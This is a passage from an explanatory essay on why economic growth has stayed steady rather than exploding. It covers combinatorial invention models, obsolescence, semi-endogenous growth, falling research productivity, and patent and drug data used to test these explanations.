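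If citations measured how quickly old technologies fall out of use, the number of patents should therefore have grown only linearly, unless something else was speeding up invention, but it has grown exponentially. Citations probably exaggerate the loss, because the designer of a new phone uses transistors without citing the original transistor patents. Higham and colleagues also warn that inventors, attorneys and patent examiners all add citations, for different reasons. New patents still combine most old technologies, which suggests that inventors rarely abandon one altogether.

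Even a small core of permanently useful inventions would bring the explosion back. Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues found that citations to well-known papers usually fall exponentially towards a plateau above zero. Suppose that in Solé and colleagues' example each invention permanently kept 1% of its original usefulness. The effective stock would then be about 500,000 plus 1% of N, so it would never level off. Growth would look linear for a while and then accelerate, and N would become infinite at around time 510 instead of 250. Electric motors, transistors and the wheel have arguably kept far more than 1% of their original usefulness.

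### When linear growth in ideas is enough

Output can grow exponentially even if knowledge ages fast enough to make the number of ideas grow linearly. This happens in Caballero and Jaffe's model, where each new idea raises the quality of the best product by a fixed percentage. Old ideas lose their usefulness exponentially as newer ones accumulate, which keeps the effective stock of knowledge constant. If an economy invents twice as fast, its knowledge also goes out of date twice as fast, so the number of ideas per researcher stays the same. Growth is therefore exponential at any speed of ageing.

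Delays in learning about new ideas slow growth slightly. Caballero and Jaffe estimate that an idea takes one to two years on average to reach other inventors. When ideas become obsolete faster, they lose more of their usefulness before others can build on them. With an average delay of 18 months, the rise in obsolescence from 3% to 12% a year would have made each researcher about 11% less productive.

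Their model is the strongest argument for obsolescence, because it prevents the explosion and produces steady growth without requiring an exponent to take an exact value. It assumes that every idea brings the same percentage improvement, which fishing out makes doubtful. It also implies that doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. Caballero and Jaffe find that new ideas have become less useful to later inventors, and estimate that the stock of useful knowledge fell by about 30% between 1960 and 1990. But that loss would offset only a small part of an increase like the sixfold rise in US research employment.

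## The supply of researchers

Jones (1995) argued that the record contradicts models like Caballero and Jaffe's, in which more researchers mean faster growth, and he changed the standard model of research to fit the record. In his version, research still creates growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. Economists call this *semi-endogenous growth* because research happens inside the model, while growth in the number of researchers comes from outside it.

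### From researchers to growth

Let N be the stock of ideas and R the number of researchers. The semi-endogenous equation is

dN/dt = aR^λN^φ

where a is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, so that twice as many of them make less than twice as many discoveries. The exponent φ measures how old ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is above zero, researchers find more when they have more to build on. If φ is below zero, they find less, because the easier ideas have gone.

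Dividing by N gives the growth rate:

g = aR^λ / N^(1−φ)

This stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the top grows at λn and the bottom at (1 − φ)g. Setting the two equal gives

g = λn / (1 − φ)

The table shows long-run growth when λ is 1.

| φ | Researchers grow by 1% a year | Researchers grow by 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
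| 0.5 | 2% | 8% |
| 0 | 1% | 4% |
| −1 | 0.5% | 2% |
| −2 | 0.33% | 1.33% |

If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, the growth of ideas settles into an exponential at every value of φ below 1, because the growth rate corrects itself. Suppose λ is 1, φ is −1 and the number of researchers grows by 4% a year. If ideas grew by 3% a year, N² would grow by 6%, faster than R, and the growth rate of ideas would fall towards 2%. If ideas grew by only 1%, their growth rate would rise towards 2%. With a constant number of researchers, growth keeps slowing. At φ = 1 the growth rate is aR^λ, so it rises whenever R does. Above 1, the number of ideas reaches infinity in a finite time even if R never changes.

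Population matters for income per person because any number of people can use the same idea. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) compares computers with software. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use the same spreadsheet program once somebody has written it. So if productivity is proportional to N, a larger population with more researchers makes everyone richer. With φ at −1 and λ at 1, permanently doubling the number of researchers would temporarily raise growth and leave productivity 41% higher than it would have been.

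### Why φ might be below 1

The pairwise equation has φ = 2, so semi-endogenous growth needs something to offset the advantage of having more ingredients. Limited research time alone offsets much of it. If each researcher can test a fixed number of combinations a year, and the hit rate is constant, new ideas arrive in proportion to R. The number of ingredients makes no difference, so φ is zero. This is Weitzman's limit with time in place of money, and the stock of ideas eventually grows at the same rate as the number of researchers.

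Cortês and colleagues similarly suggest that, in the TAP equation, the number of inventors might limit how many inventions people can generate and test, as food limits an animal population. They call the equation with this limit "logistic TAP" and leave it for future work. The usual logistic model subtracts a multiple of N² from growth, which wouldn't be enough here because 2^N eventually outgrows any multiple of N². A ceiling on discoveries per inventor would be enough.

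Fishing out lowers φ further. In Kortum's model, frontier productivity Z equals K^(1/β), where K is the number of draws and β is the exponent of the Pareto tail. If each researcher makes one draw a year, K grows by R a year, and

dZ/dt = RZ^(1−β) / β

This is the semi-endogenous equation with λ = 1 and φ = 1 − β. A growing number of researchers supplies the draws that Kortum's model needs and the new ingredients that Jones's combinatorial model needs.

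φ could still be 1 or higher, because computers, microscopes and gene sequencers let each researcher test more than before. That would be the case if a 1% rise in the stock of ideas raised each researcher's yearly discoveries by 1% or more. A growing research force would then make growth accelerate.

### Research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) tested whether φ is 1. It defined research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. This ratio would be constant if φ and λ were both 1. Research budgets also pay for equipment and materials, so the paper divided spending by the average earnings of college-educated men to get the number of researchers the money could have hired.

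| Case | Period | Research effort multiplied by | Research productivity divided by | Yearly fall in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 | 5.1% |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 | 9.9% |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | 23 | 19 | 7.3% |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | 6 | 12 | 6.1% |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | 11 | 4 | 3.4% |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9 | 5 | 3.5% |
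| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 16 | 23 | 10.1% |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24 | 25 | 7.2% |

The chip figures concern Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. For crops, Bloom and colleagues compared growth in yields with research on seeds. For the two diseases, they compared the years of life saved by falling death rates with the number of published clinical trials. Research productivity also fell in more than 85% of the publicly traded firms in their sample, by about 10% a year on average.

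Some of these results depend on what counts as research. If research on pesticides and herbicides is included, research productivity for cotton rose by 1.3% a year. For cancer as a whole, research productivity fell by a factor of 4.8 if research is measured by clinical trials, but by only 1.2 if it is measured by all publications. The result for chips is more robust, since research productivity fell eightfold even on the most conservative measure of spending.

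Research productivity can fall fast even when φ is fairly high. Chip density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold, so each doubling of density raised the effort needed for the next one by only about 14%. In the economy as a whole, each doubling of productivity raised the effort needed for the next about eightfold. Assuming that λ is 1, Jones puts φ at about 0.8 for chips and −2 for the US economy. His figures imply a φ of −5 or −6 for corn and soybeans.

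These values come from comparing growth in research with growth in output, so on their own they only describe the historical record, as a falling hit rate does. The case studies are evidence that the pattern also holds within narrow fields, where researchers can measure progress directly.

### Fewer ideas, or less growth from them?

Falling research productivity needn't mean that researchers have fewer ideas. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a fixed percentage improvement, and they accept that a title about exponential growth getting harder to achieve would in some ways be more accurate than "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" If the number of new ideas per researcher rose with the square root of the existing stock (φ = 0.5), a tenfold increase in the stock would roughly triple that number, but each researcher's contribution to the growth rate would fall to about a third of what it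 was.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) studied separately how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth. They matched patents to US firms from 1977 onwards. Among firms in the official research surveys, patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose by about half over four decades. Citations per dollar also rose, as did breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones. Patents per dollar fell only among publicly traded firms, which hold a shrinking share of US patents.

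Fort and colleagues also found no weakening of the link between a firm's patents and its growth. When a firm's stock of patents grew by an extra 10 percentage points over five years, its sales per worker grew by an extra 1.2 points in 1977–82 and 3.7 points in 2012–17. Instead, the part of growth that patents, firm size and firm age don't explain has declined since the early 1990s. They suggest that firms may now benefit less from each other's ideas, perhaps because very large firms keep competitors from using theirs. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly argues that ideas may have become harder to sell.

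This is good evidence against a simple shortage of patentable ideas since the 1970s, though the link between patents and sales is a correlation, and many ideas never become patents. It has little bearing on the earlier decades, when most of the fall in research productivity happened. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, research productivity in the whole economy fell 41-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s but only 1.7-fold from the 1980s to the 2000s. Teng's drug data are consistent with both views, since new functional groups have become rarer while companies have kept finding new ways to combine the known ones.

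Both sides accept that a large rise in research didn't raise the growth rate, but they disagree about why. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that the reason affects how much we should expect to gain from adding researchers, including artificial ones. More researchers would help if discoveries are the bottleneck, but much of their effort could be wasted if firms have become worse at using each other's discoveries.

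### The burden of knowledge

Research may also get harder because newcomers have to master what others have discovered before they can add to it, and the amount to master keeps growing. The economist Benjamin Jones called this the *burden of knowledge*.

Researchers can respond by studying for longer, which leaves less time for research. For someone who retires at 65, starting at 30 instead of 25 shortens a career by an eighth. Or they can specialize in a narrower field and work with people who know other fields. Bloom and colleagues report that Benjamin Jones found signs of both in his 2009 paper: inventors were older when they first patented, and research teams had generally grown.

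The burden of knowledge especially limits the combinations a researcher can consider. Someone who knows 100 ingredients can think of 4,950 pairs, whether the world has a thousand ingredients or a million. If people worked alone and never learned more than that, the number of pairs they could think of would grow only with the number of people. Two specialists with no knowledge in common can consider 19,900 pairs between them, 10,000 of which combine their fields. But they have to explain their fields to each other, and each project takes two people's time.

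Unlike fishing out, the burden of knowledge would slow research even if good ideas were as common as ever. It doesn't have to grow as fast as the stock of ideas, because a good theory can save people from learning many separate facts. We don't know how much of the fall in research productivity it explains. Fort and colleagues note that Benjamin Jones's paper doesn't link inventors' ages or team sizes to total output in the data.

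### More people, more ideas, more people

The semi-endogenous equation can also explain why growth accelerated for thousands of years before it became steady. In 1993 Michael Kremer combined two older theories. One is that a larger population has more ideas. The other, which goes back to Thomas Malthus, is that population grows until it has used up any gain in output per person. Together they form a loop in which new ideas allow the population to grow, and the larger population then produces more ideas.

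Suppose the amount of land is fixed and land earns a third of output. Output per person is then proportional to N/L^(1/3), where L is population. If births and deaths keep it at subsistence level, L must be proportional to N³. And if a constant share of people come up with new ideas, so is R. Putting this into the semi-endogenous equation gives

dN/dt ∝ N^(3λ+φ)

With λ = 1 and φ = −1, this is the pairwise equation, although the model does not involve combining ideas. The stock of ideas would reach infinity in a finite time despite strong fishing out, because the number of people looking for ideas rises faster than the difficulty of finding them.

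The loop ended when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. New ideas then raised incomes instead of population, so N no longer increased R. If R grows at a steady rate for other reasons, the same equation with the same φ gives exponential growth. This accounts for both the long acceleration and the steady growth after it, the two facts Davidson wanted explained.

Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with each other, and found that those with larger initial populations had faster technological change. This supports the claim that more people produce more ideas, although there are few such societies to compare.

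Modern estimates of φ fit the history less well. At φ = −2, Jones's figure for the US economy, the exponent in the equation above is 1, so the loop would have produced exponential growth with no acceleration. A smaller share for land would restore the acceleration, and φ may have been higher when more easy ideas remained to be found. But if φ can change that much, this weakens the claim that one unchanging equation covers both periods.

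### Growth that can't continue forever

Population growth explains only a small part of recent US growth, even by Jones's estimate. He roughly breaks down the 2% yearly growth in output per person since the 1950s as follows.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 | People can't spend their whole lives in school |
| More people in jobs | 0.2 | Everyone who can work has a job |
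| Better use of talent | 0.3 | No talent is left in the wrong job |
| A larger share of people in research | 0.7 | Everyone is a researcher |
| Population growth | 0.3 | Population stops growing |

The better use of talent comes largely from less discrimination against women and Black Americans. Jones stresses that this figure is uncertain. To separate the last two rows, he assumes that λ/(1 − φ) is a third and that the labour force grows by 1% a year, and assigns the rest of the growth from new ideas to the rising share of people in research.

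Four of the five sources are temporary, and growth would fall to 0.3% a year once they ran out. This weakens semi-endogenous growth as an explanation of past growth. The equation gives steady growth when the number of researchers grows steadily, but for decades that number grew much faster than population because research took a growing share of workers. The theory doesn't explain why that growing share, together with schooling and the other temporary sources, kept growth near 2%.

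The share of people in research could keep rising for a long time. Jones counts fewer than 10 million full-time researchers among more than 7 billion people. If that number grew by 3% a year while population stayed constant, a tenth of humanity would be doing research in about 145 years. But growth in the number of researchers has already slowed. US research employment grew by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1% from 2003 to 2018. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. If these lower rates last, the formula implies that long-run growth will also be about a third lower. With China and Russia included, the rate fell only from 3.2% (measured from 1991) to 3.0%, but Jones doubts that all of China's research should count, since some of it has gone into catching up with other countries.

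If the share of people in research stopped rising today and the number of researchers then grew by 1% a year, growth would slow gradually. With φ at −2, the contribution of new ideas to growth would take about 29 years to fall from 1 percentage point to 0.67, halfway to its long-run value of 0.33. With φ at 0.8, as for chips, such adjustments can take centuries.

Jones argues that better researchers can't substitute for more researchers indefinitely. If each year of education makes a person 5% more productive, 20 years makes them about 2.7 times as productive, but the next generation with 20 years of education is no more productive than the last. Researcher quality could grow exponentially only if the speed at which people learn were exactly proportional to how much their parents knew, and he sees essentially no evidence that it is.

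### Can growth do without more people?

Many economists use *fully endogenous* models, in which a constant population can sustain exponential growth. The early ones set φ to 1 and so predicted that growth would accelerate as research expanded. To avoid this prediction, several economists, including Peter Howitt and Pietro Peretto, proposed in the late 1990s that a larger economy makes more kinds of product and researchers spread out across them. If 1,000 researchers work on 10 products, each product has 100. With 2,000 researchers and 20 products, each still has 100, so each improves at the same rate. Growth then depends on the number of researchers per product, so the population can grow without raising the growth rate, and growth continues if the population stops growing.

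These models need φ to be exactly 1 within each product, and the number of products to rise in exact proportion to the number of researchers. If each doubling of researchers came with only 1.9 times as many products, the number of researchers per product would keep rising, and so would the growth rate.

Bloom and colleagues chose narrow fields partly to test these models. In chips and crops, research effort per product rose many times over, but progress didn't speed up. Their figures for the whole economy also show a steep fall in research productivity. Those figures would include any gains from inventing new fields, as in the move from steam to electricity to semiconductors, which could offset falling productivity within each field. The evidence therefore favours a φ below 1, at least where economists have looked.

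Semi-endogenous models also rely on an exact exponent, since they assume that population grows in proportion to its size. Jones answers that reproduction works this way, with one cell becoming two, then four, then eight. That is a better reason than anyone has given for setting φ to exactly 1. But people, unlike bacteria, decide how many children to have, so nothing keeps the population growth rate constant.

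### Falling populations

In 2015–2020, women in high-income countries had an average of 1.7 children, fewer than the two or slightly more needed to keep a population stable. Deaths already outnumbered births in Japan, Germany, Italy and Spain. If population stops growing and the share of people in research stays constant, productivity growth slows towards zero, but productivity still rises without limit. With φ at −2, growth from new ideas that starts at 1% a year would fall to 0.25% after a century.

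A shrinking population has a more drastic effect. Suppose the number of researchers falls at a rate q each year, so that R = R(0)e^(−qt). Putting this into the semi-endogenous equation and integrating over all future time gives a finite stock of ideas:

N(∞) / N(0) = (1 + (1 − φ)g₀/(λq))^(1/(1−φ))

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. The table shows how many times its starting level productivity would eventually reach if g₀ is 1% and λ is 1.

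| φ | Researchers decline by 0.5% a year | Researchers decline by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 2.7 |

The last row uses the limit of the formula as φ approaches 1, which is e^(g₀/(λq)). Even in the basic fully endogenous model, living standards stop rising if the number of researchers keeps shrinking. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" outcome, after a book on falling birth rates. In these models, living standards rise forever if families average 2.2 children but level off if they average 1.9.

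The number of researchers can keep rising for generations after population starts to fall, if more people get the chance to do research. Women made up less than 12% of US inventors in 2016, and China and India each have more people than the United States, or than Western Europe and Japan combined. Jones thinks the world could eventually have three or even seven times as many researchers. By his estimate of λ/(1 − φ), that would raise incomes by 44% or 91% in the long run. If half the gain came within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to yearly growth, about as much as population growth has contributed since the 1950s.

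## Evidence that separates the explanations

Several of the explanations can produce growth of 2% a year, so that growth rate can't show which one is right. Kortum's model produces it if the distribution has a Pareto tail with an exponent of 2 and the number of draws grows by 4% a year. Jones's model produces it if the tail is thin and the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year. Weitzman's model produces it if the cost per success is constant, and Caballero and Jaffe's does if each idea improves a product by a fixed percentage. Each model includes at least one number that nobody has measured separately, so economists can choose its value to fit the growth record.

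The models' predictions differ on whether the yearly number of valuable ideas stays constant or rises, and on whether invention needs many new ingredients or can continue by combining old ones. They also differ on how growth responds to a change in the number of researchers, the cost of a test or the hit rate.

### Does the flow of valuable ideas rise?

Kortum and Jones both count an idea as valuable if it beats the best existing one, and both use patents to measure these ideas. Kortum's model predicts that their number stays constant from year to year, while Jones's predicts that it rises. In Kortum's model, for example, a million products that each get a new best idea every 25 years would always yield 40,000 such ideas a year.

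The patent record matched Kortum's prediction when he wrote. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in 1915, 1950 and 1985. Jones extended the series to 2019, when US inventors received 186,000 patents and the total, including foreign inventors, was 390,000. He also looked at academic publications and breakthrough patents.

| Series | Period | Change | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
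| Patents to US inventors | 1915–1985 | Almost none | About 0% |
| Patents to US inventors | 1985–2019 | 4.7 times | 4.6% |
| Breakthrough patents | 1900–1980 | 4 times | 1.7% |
| Breakthrough patents | 1980–2002 | About 8 times | 10% |
| Breakthrough patents outside computers and electronics | 1950–2002 | 2.8 times | 2.0% |
| Academic publications | 1970–2020 | 5 to 9 times | 3.3–4.4% |

If each patent still raised productivity by the same percentage, the increase in patents to US inventors since 1985 would have pushed growth from 2% to about 9%. Growth did not rise. Either the average patent now adds less, as Jones's model predicts, or patents no longer measure invention the way they did in 1985.

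Jones accepts that legal reforms may have made patents from 1980 and 2020 hard to compare. The law may have distorted the earlier figures too. Rogerson compared the legal standard for what counts as an invention with productivity growth and counts of significant patents, and found that for nearly two centuries US courts weakened patent rights about a decade after technological progress sped up and strengthened them about a decade after it slowed. If weaker rights discouraged patenting, the courts may have held patent counts down after periods of rapid invention. The law could then account for the flat counts up to 1985 as much as for the rise afterwards.

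Jones answers this objection by looking at breakthrough patents, since inventors would probably have patented a major advance under either set of rules. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) identifies breakthroughs by comparing the texts of more than nine million US patents filed since 1840, giving most weight to words that had been rare in earlier patents. It measures a patent's importance by dividing its total similarity to patents from the years after it by its total similarity to patents from the five years before it. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an alternating-current motor scores well because few earlier patents mentioned alternating current and a great many later ones did. A 1990 General Motors patent for an alternating-current ignition system scores lower because it resembles both earlier and later patents. Breakthroughs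 are the patents in the top tenth.

The measure is informative but rough. Kelly and colleagues checked it against about 250 historically significant patents, which on average ranked above 74% of all patents, but pasteurization and Morse code ranked in the bottom fifth. A rush of patenting can also create false breakthroughs. Suppose a patent is equally similar to earlier and later patents, but inventors file 10,000 patents in the five years before it and 20,000 in the five years after. Its importance score is then 2 instead of 1. Subtracting the average score for each year corrects for a general rise in patenting, but not for a rush in a single field. Kelly and colleagues cite software as a field where people have become more inclined to patent. Breakthroughs in computers and electronics grew by 9.1% a year between 1950 and 2002, so the 2.0% growth in other fields is better evidence of a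 general rise in breakthroughs.

Breakthroughs also rose unevenly. They increased until the late 1930s, collapsed during the Second World War, and stayed fairly level from 1950 to 1980. Fort and colleagues found that breakthroughs by US firms surged after the late 1970s, then fell sharply and only began to recover by 2011. Yet output per person grew fastest, at 2.5% a year, between 1950 and 1973, when breakthroughs were fairly level. Jones suggests that long and variable lags might explain the mismatch, and the boom after 1950 could have come from the inventions of the 1920s and 1930s. But with lags of unknown length, almost any series of breakthroughs could fit steady growth.

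A rise in total patents could also be consistent with Kortum's model if the number of products has grown. The model predicts a constant number of records per product, so twice as many products would bring twice as many patents without faster growth. Jones looked at 129 classes of technology between 1950 and 1990, before most of the surge in patenting. Patents increased in all but eight, and the weighted average growth rate was 3.6% a year. The exceptions were mostly in industries that were declining or moving abroad, such as leather, railways and textile treatment. Because patents increased in so many classes, new classes are unlikely to account for the whole rise, but a class such as computing contains many products that didn't exist in 1950.

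Much of that growth probably came from foreign inventors, since US inventors received about as many patents in 1985 as in 1950. Jones argues that foreign patents belong in the count because a country can use ideas from anywhere. Ideas do cross borders, but the count may also have risen because foreign firms began filing US patents on inventions they would once have patented only at home.

Fort and colleagues' data on firms offer a different test of Jones's and Kortum's models. In the simplest version of Jones's model, productivity is proportional to the number of records so far, so 10% more patents always bring 10% more productivity. In Kortum's model, each record raises productivity by the same percentage, so 10% more patents bring a larger gain when the existing stock is larger. Fort and colleagues found that the link between a firm's growth in patents and its growth in sales per worker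 was strongest in the later years. This is closer to Kortum's prediction, although a correlation among firms is a weak test of a model of the whole economy.

Overall, the evidence makes a constant flow of ideas doubtful but doesn't establish Jones's alternative. Publication counts add little evidence, because a paper doesn't have to improve on the best existing technology, and more scientists would publish more papers under almost any theory.

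### New ingredients or new combinations?

The US patent office labels each patent with codes for the technologies that make it new. Code 505/160, for example, stands for measuring or testing devices that use superconductors above 30 kelvin. In *Invention as a combinatorial process* (2015), Youn, Strumsky and colleagues treated the codes as ingredients and counted their combinations in US patents from 1790 to 2010. Of these patents, 77% had at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, compared with about 12% of recent ones.

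Codes, combinations and patents grew together until about 1870. After that, patents and combinations kept growing at the same pace, while new codes became much rarer. Inventors had used about 150,000 codes by the late nineteenth century, and there were only about 161,000 when Youn and colleagues wrote. Yet throughout the two centuries, about 60% of patents introduced a new combination of codes, and the rest reused an existing one.

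Inventors have used only a small fraction of the possible combinations. The 161,000 codes form about 13 billion pairs. Even if each of the nine million patents in Kelly and colleagues' data had used a different pair, they would have covered only about one pair in 1,400, and larger combinations are far more numerous. The number of combinations that inventors use has risen in proportion to the number of patents, not the number of possible combinations. We would expect this if money or researchers' time limits invention, but a hit rate that falls as ingredients accumulate would produce the same pattern.

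The constant 60% also counts against the two-scale TAP model, in which improvements to single items dominate until combinations suddenly overtake them. New combinations have been the larger source for two centuries, but their share has not grown. This result and Clancy's finding that novel connections between technologies have become rarer since the 1950s can both hold, because the two studies count different things. If inventors have already paired A with B, B with C, and A with C, a patent that uses all three together is a new combination but contains no new pair.

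The slowdown in new codes is probably exaggerated. When the patent office creates a code, it goes back and applies it to every earlier patent that fits. A code created in 1990 can therefore appear to date from 1880 if a single patent from that year used the technology. Some recent technologies may also not have had their own codes yet.

Bellina and colleagues used the contrast between codes and patents to explain why patents haven't exploded. They found that the number of codes grew linearly up to 1980, while patents have grown exponentially since about 1900. In their version of the TAP equation, the number of patents that arrive with each new code is proportional to

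(1 + α)^C

where C is the number of codes and α is the factor by which each additional part reduces a combination's chance of success. Every new code raises this number by the same percentage. If codes arrive at a constant pace, patents grow exponentially, without the ageing that Solé and colleagues needed to slow their model down.

The explosion disappears in Bellina and colleagues' model because only codes, not patents, can be combined. In Clancy's example and the usual TAP equation, every success can go into further combinations. Excluding patents may be realistic, since most inventions are finished products or small improvements that nobody builds on. But the model assumes that the number of codes grows linearly and doesn't explain why. It also implies that invention would stop if no new codes appeared, even though billions of pairs of existing codes remain untried.

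With a thin tail, Jones's model gives steady growth only if the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so linear growth in ingredients would be evidence against it. The number of codes has risen by only about 7% since the late nineteenth century. In the simplest version of his model, that would have raised productivity by about 7%, whereas US output per person rose about 17-fold between 1870 and 2014. Jones could reply that his ingredients include every useful idea, not just the broad technologies that codes describe. Acemoglu and Azar's model, which adds one good per period and draws from a Pareto tail, fits the code data more easily.

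The patent data also weaken the case for obsolescence. Jones cites a finding by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas that new patents still use more than 80% of all the technologies ever developed. If old technologies mostly remain in use, obsolescence can't be what keeps the number of ingredients down. Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas also found that the share of patents based on a novel combination has risen over time, whereas Youn and colleagues found no trend. The two studies define novelty differently, but in both, combination is the larger source of invention.

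Inventors' ability to use those ingredients depends partly on how they organize research. *Inventing modern invention* (2024) attributes almost all of the rise in teamwork among US inventors between 1920 and 1945 to firms and their research labs. Labs produced a disproportionate share of the inventions that relied on radically new combinations, especially when teams filed the patents. The ingredients were available to everyone, so their number alone can't explain the difference between labs and other inventors.

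### Splitting drugs into their parts

Patent codes describe technologies only roughly, and examiners decide which ones to apply. A computer can identify certain parts of a molecule, called functional groups, the same way every time, so Teng treated these groups as ingredients. Acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol, has two of them attached to a ring of carbon atoms. Teng ran a standard chemistry program on 13,786 anti-allergic drugs from 310 firms and found 1,044 different groups. Most of these drugs were candidates that firms had patented before testing them in people, so the data include many that never reached the market.

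Teng called a drug novel if it contained a group that no earlier anti-allergic drug had used. Recombinations used only known groups, but in a combination new to the firm. Refinements reused a combination the firm had already made. Between 1990 and 2010, 79% of new drugs were recombinations, 13% were novel and 8% were refinements. If recombinations must be new to the whole market, not just to the firm, their share falls to 65%.

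Over those two decades, novel drugs fell from 20% of the total to 8%, while recombinations rose from 68% to 82%. The average drug also became more complex, going from 4.3 groups in 1990–1995 to 5.4 in 2006–2010. The number of new drugs stayed at around 650 a year, which looks more like Kortum's constant flow than Jones's rising one, although a new drug candidate isn't necessarily better than existing drugs.

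The study also shows how a firm's inventions increase with its ingredients, which here are functional groups. A firm with twice as many groups has about four times as many possible pairs, and vastly more larger sets. But after allowing for the number of drugs a firm had already patented, Teng found that 1% more groups went with only 0.88% more new drugs over the next five years. Twice as many groups would therefore go with about 1.8 times as many new drugs. Something other than the number of possible combinations limited these firms, most likely the number of candidates they could afford to make and test.

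To estimate how much recombination contributes to growth, Teng built a model in which firms can look for groups that are new to them or recombine those they already have. As the industry's pool of known groups expands, a group that is new to one firm is more likely to have been used by another. With values fitted to the data, the chance that such a group is new to the whole market starts at 29% and falls towards zero. When Teng removed recombination from the model, the yearly rate at which new products displaced old ones fell from 9.3% to 1.7%. This rate determines growth in the model, so growth was about 80% lower at first and eventually fell to zero. Removing only recombination within firms reduced growth by 30%.

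The first of these results follows almost directly from the fact that about 80% of new products in the model already came from recombination. The eventual fall to zero follows from the assumption that new groups become ever harder to find while recombination gets no harder. That assumption has some basis, since the 1,044 groups form about ten trillion sets of five and chemists won't run out, but the most useful sets may still become harder to find. The model therefore doesn't prove that recombination can sustain growth forever. Teng's counts, which are stronger evidence, show that one industry maintained its output of new drugs for 20 years while new ingredients grew scarce.

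Teng also found that a firm had about a 15% chance each year of dropping a group it had been using, so it kept each one for six or seven years on average. But recombination across the industry kept rising, so a group that one firm drops remains available to others. Measuring obsolescence inside firms would therefore greatly overstate how fast the industry loses ingredients.

### Relaxing one limit at a time

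The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict when a limit changes. The table below starts from 2% growth and shows three permanent changes separately: the number of researchers doubles and then grows at its old rate, tests become ten times cheaper so people run ten times as many, or the hit rate doubles. The table assumes that tests are the only cost of research.

| Explanation | Researchers double | Tests get ten times cheaper | Hit rate doubles |
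|---|---|---|---|
| Constant low hit rate | Blow-up comes in half the time | Blow-up comes in a tenth of the time | Blow-up comes in half the time |
| Hit rate that falls as 1/N | Lasting rise to 4% growth | Lasting rise to 20% | Lasting rise to 4% |
| Cost of testing (Weitzman) | Lasting rise to 3.2% | Lasting rise to 9.3% | Lasting rise to 3.2% |
| Obsolescence (Caballero and Jaffe) | Lasting rise to 4% | Lasting rise to 20% | Lasting rise to 4% |
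| Limited researchers, no fishing out | One-time doubling of productivity | One-time gain of 10 times | One-time doubling |
| Fishing out, Pareto tail (Kortum) | One-time gain of 41% | One-time gain of 3.2 times | One-time gain of 41% |
| Fishing out, thin tail (Jones) | One-time doubling | One-time gain of 3% | One-time gain of 1% |

In Weitzman's row, doubling the number of researchers means doubling the share of output spent on research, and capital earns a third of income. Kortum's row uses a tail exponent of 2. Jones's row is based on draws from an exponential distribution, 100 ingredients at the time of the change, and researchers who each add the same number of ingredients a year. The gains from cheaper tests and a higher hit rate are tiny in his model because every new ingredient already doubles the number of combinations, so ten times as many tests add only as much as 3.3 extra ingredients.

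A one-time gain can take decades to arrive, so someone who looked only at the first decade might mistake it for a lasting rise in the growth rate. If the number of researchers doubled in Kortum's model, growth would jump from 2% to 4%, then fall to 3% after ten years, about 2.5% after 25, and nearly back to 2% after 50.

The data on researchers go back far enough to distinguish the explanations. US research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, by Bloom and colleagues' estimate, while growth stayed near 2%. In Weitzman's model, that increase should have raised growth to about 16%. It should have raised growth to 46% if growth is proportional to the number of researchers, as in Caballero and Jaffe's model or with a hit rate that falls as 1/N.

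Weitzman's model could still fit the record if the cost per success, measured in researchers' wages, had also risen about 23-fold. Fishing out explains such a rise, but his limit on testing doesn't. In Kortum's model, with a tail exponent of 2, a 23-fold rise in draws over 70 years gives productivity growth of a little over 2% a year. The record therefore supports the one-time gains in the lower half of the table, at least for changes in the number of researchers.

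There is much less evidence on hit rates. At the Barbados sugarcane station, choosing parent plants for particular traits greatly increased the number of successes per seedling, but successes then started getting rarer again. This looks like a one-time gain, but the evidence comes from one crop at one station.

The price of drug screening fell, but trials in people remained expensive, so the full cost of testing a drug never fell tenfold. The fall in screening prices therefore doesn't test the middle column.

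Subsidies can also have temporary or lasting effects, depending on which kind of research they support. In Teng's model, paying firms to discover new functional groups raises growth the most in the short run but leaves the long-run rate unchanged, because new groups keep getting harder to find. Spending the same amount to reward recombination raises the long-run rate. That result also depends on the assumption that recombination never gets harder. If the best combinations become harder to find too, these rewards would have only a temporary effect.

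### Limits that act together

The rows of the table treat each limit as if it were the only one, but fishing out and the cost of testing can easily occur together. Suppose each draw costs an amount c, and society spends a share s of its output on draws. If L is the population and output is ZL, the number of draws K grows according to

dK/dt = sZL/c

With a Pareto tail, Z = K^(1/β), so dividing by K gives

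growth rate of K = (s/c) × L / K^(1 − 1/β)

If β is above 1, this stays constant only when L grows as fast as K^(1 − 1/β). With population growing at rate n, the long-run growth rate of productivity is therefore

growth rate of Z = n / (β − 1)

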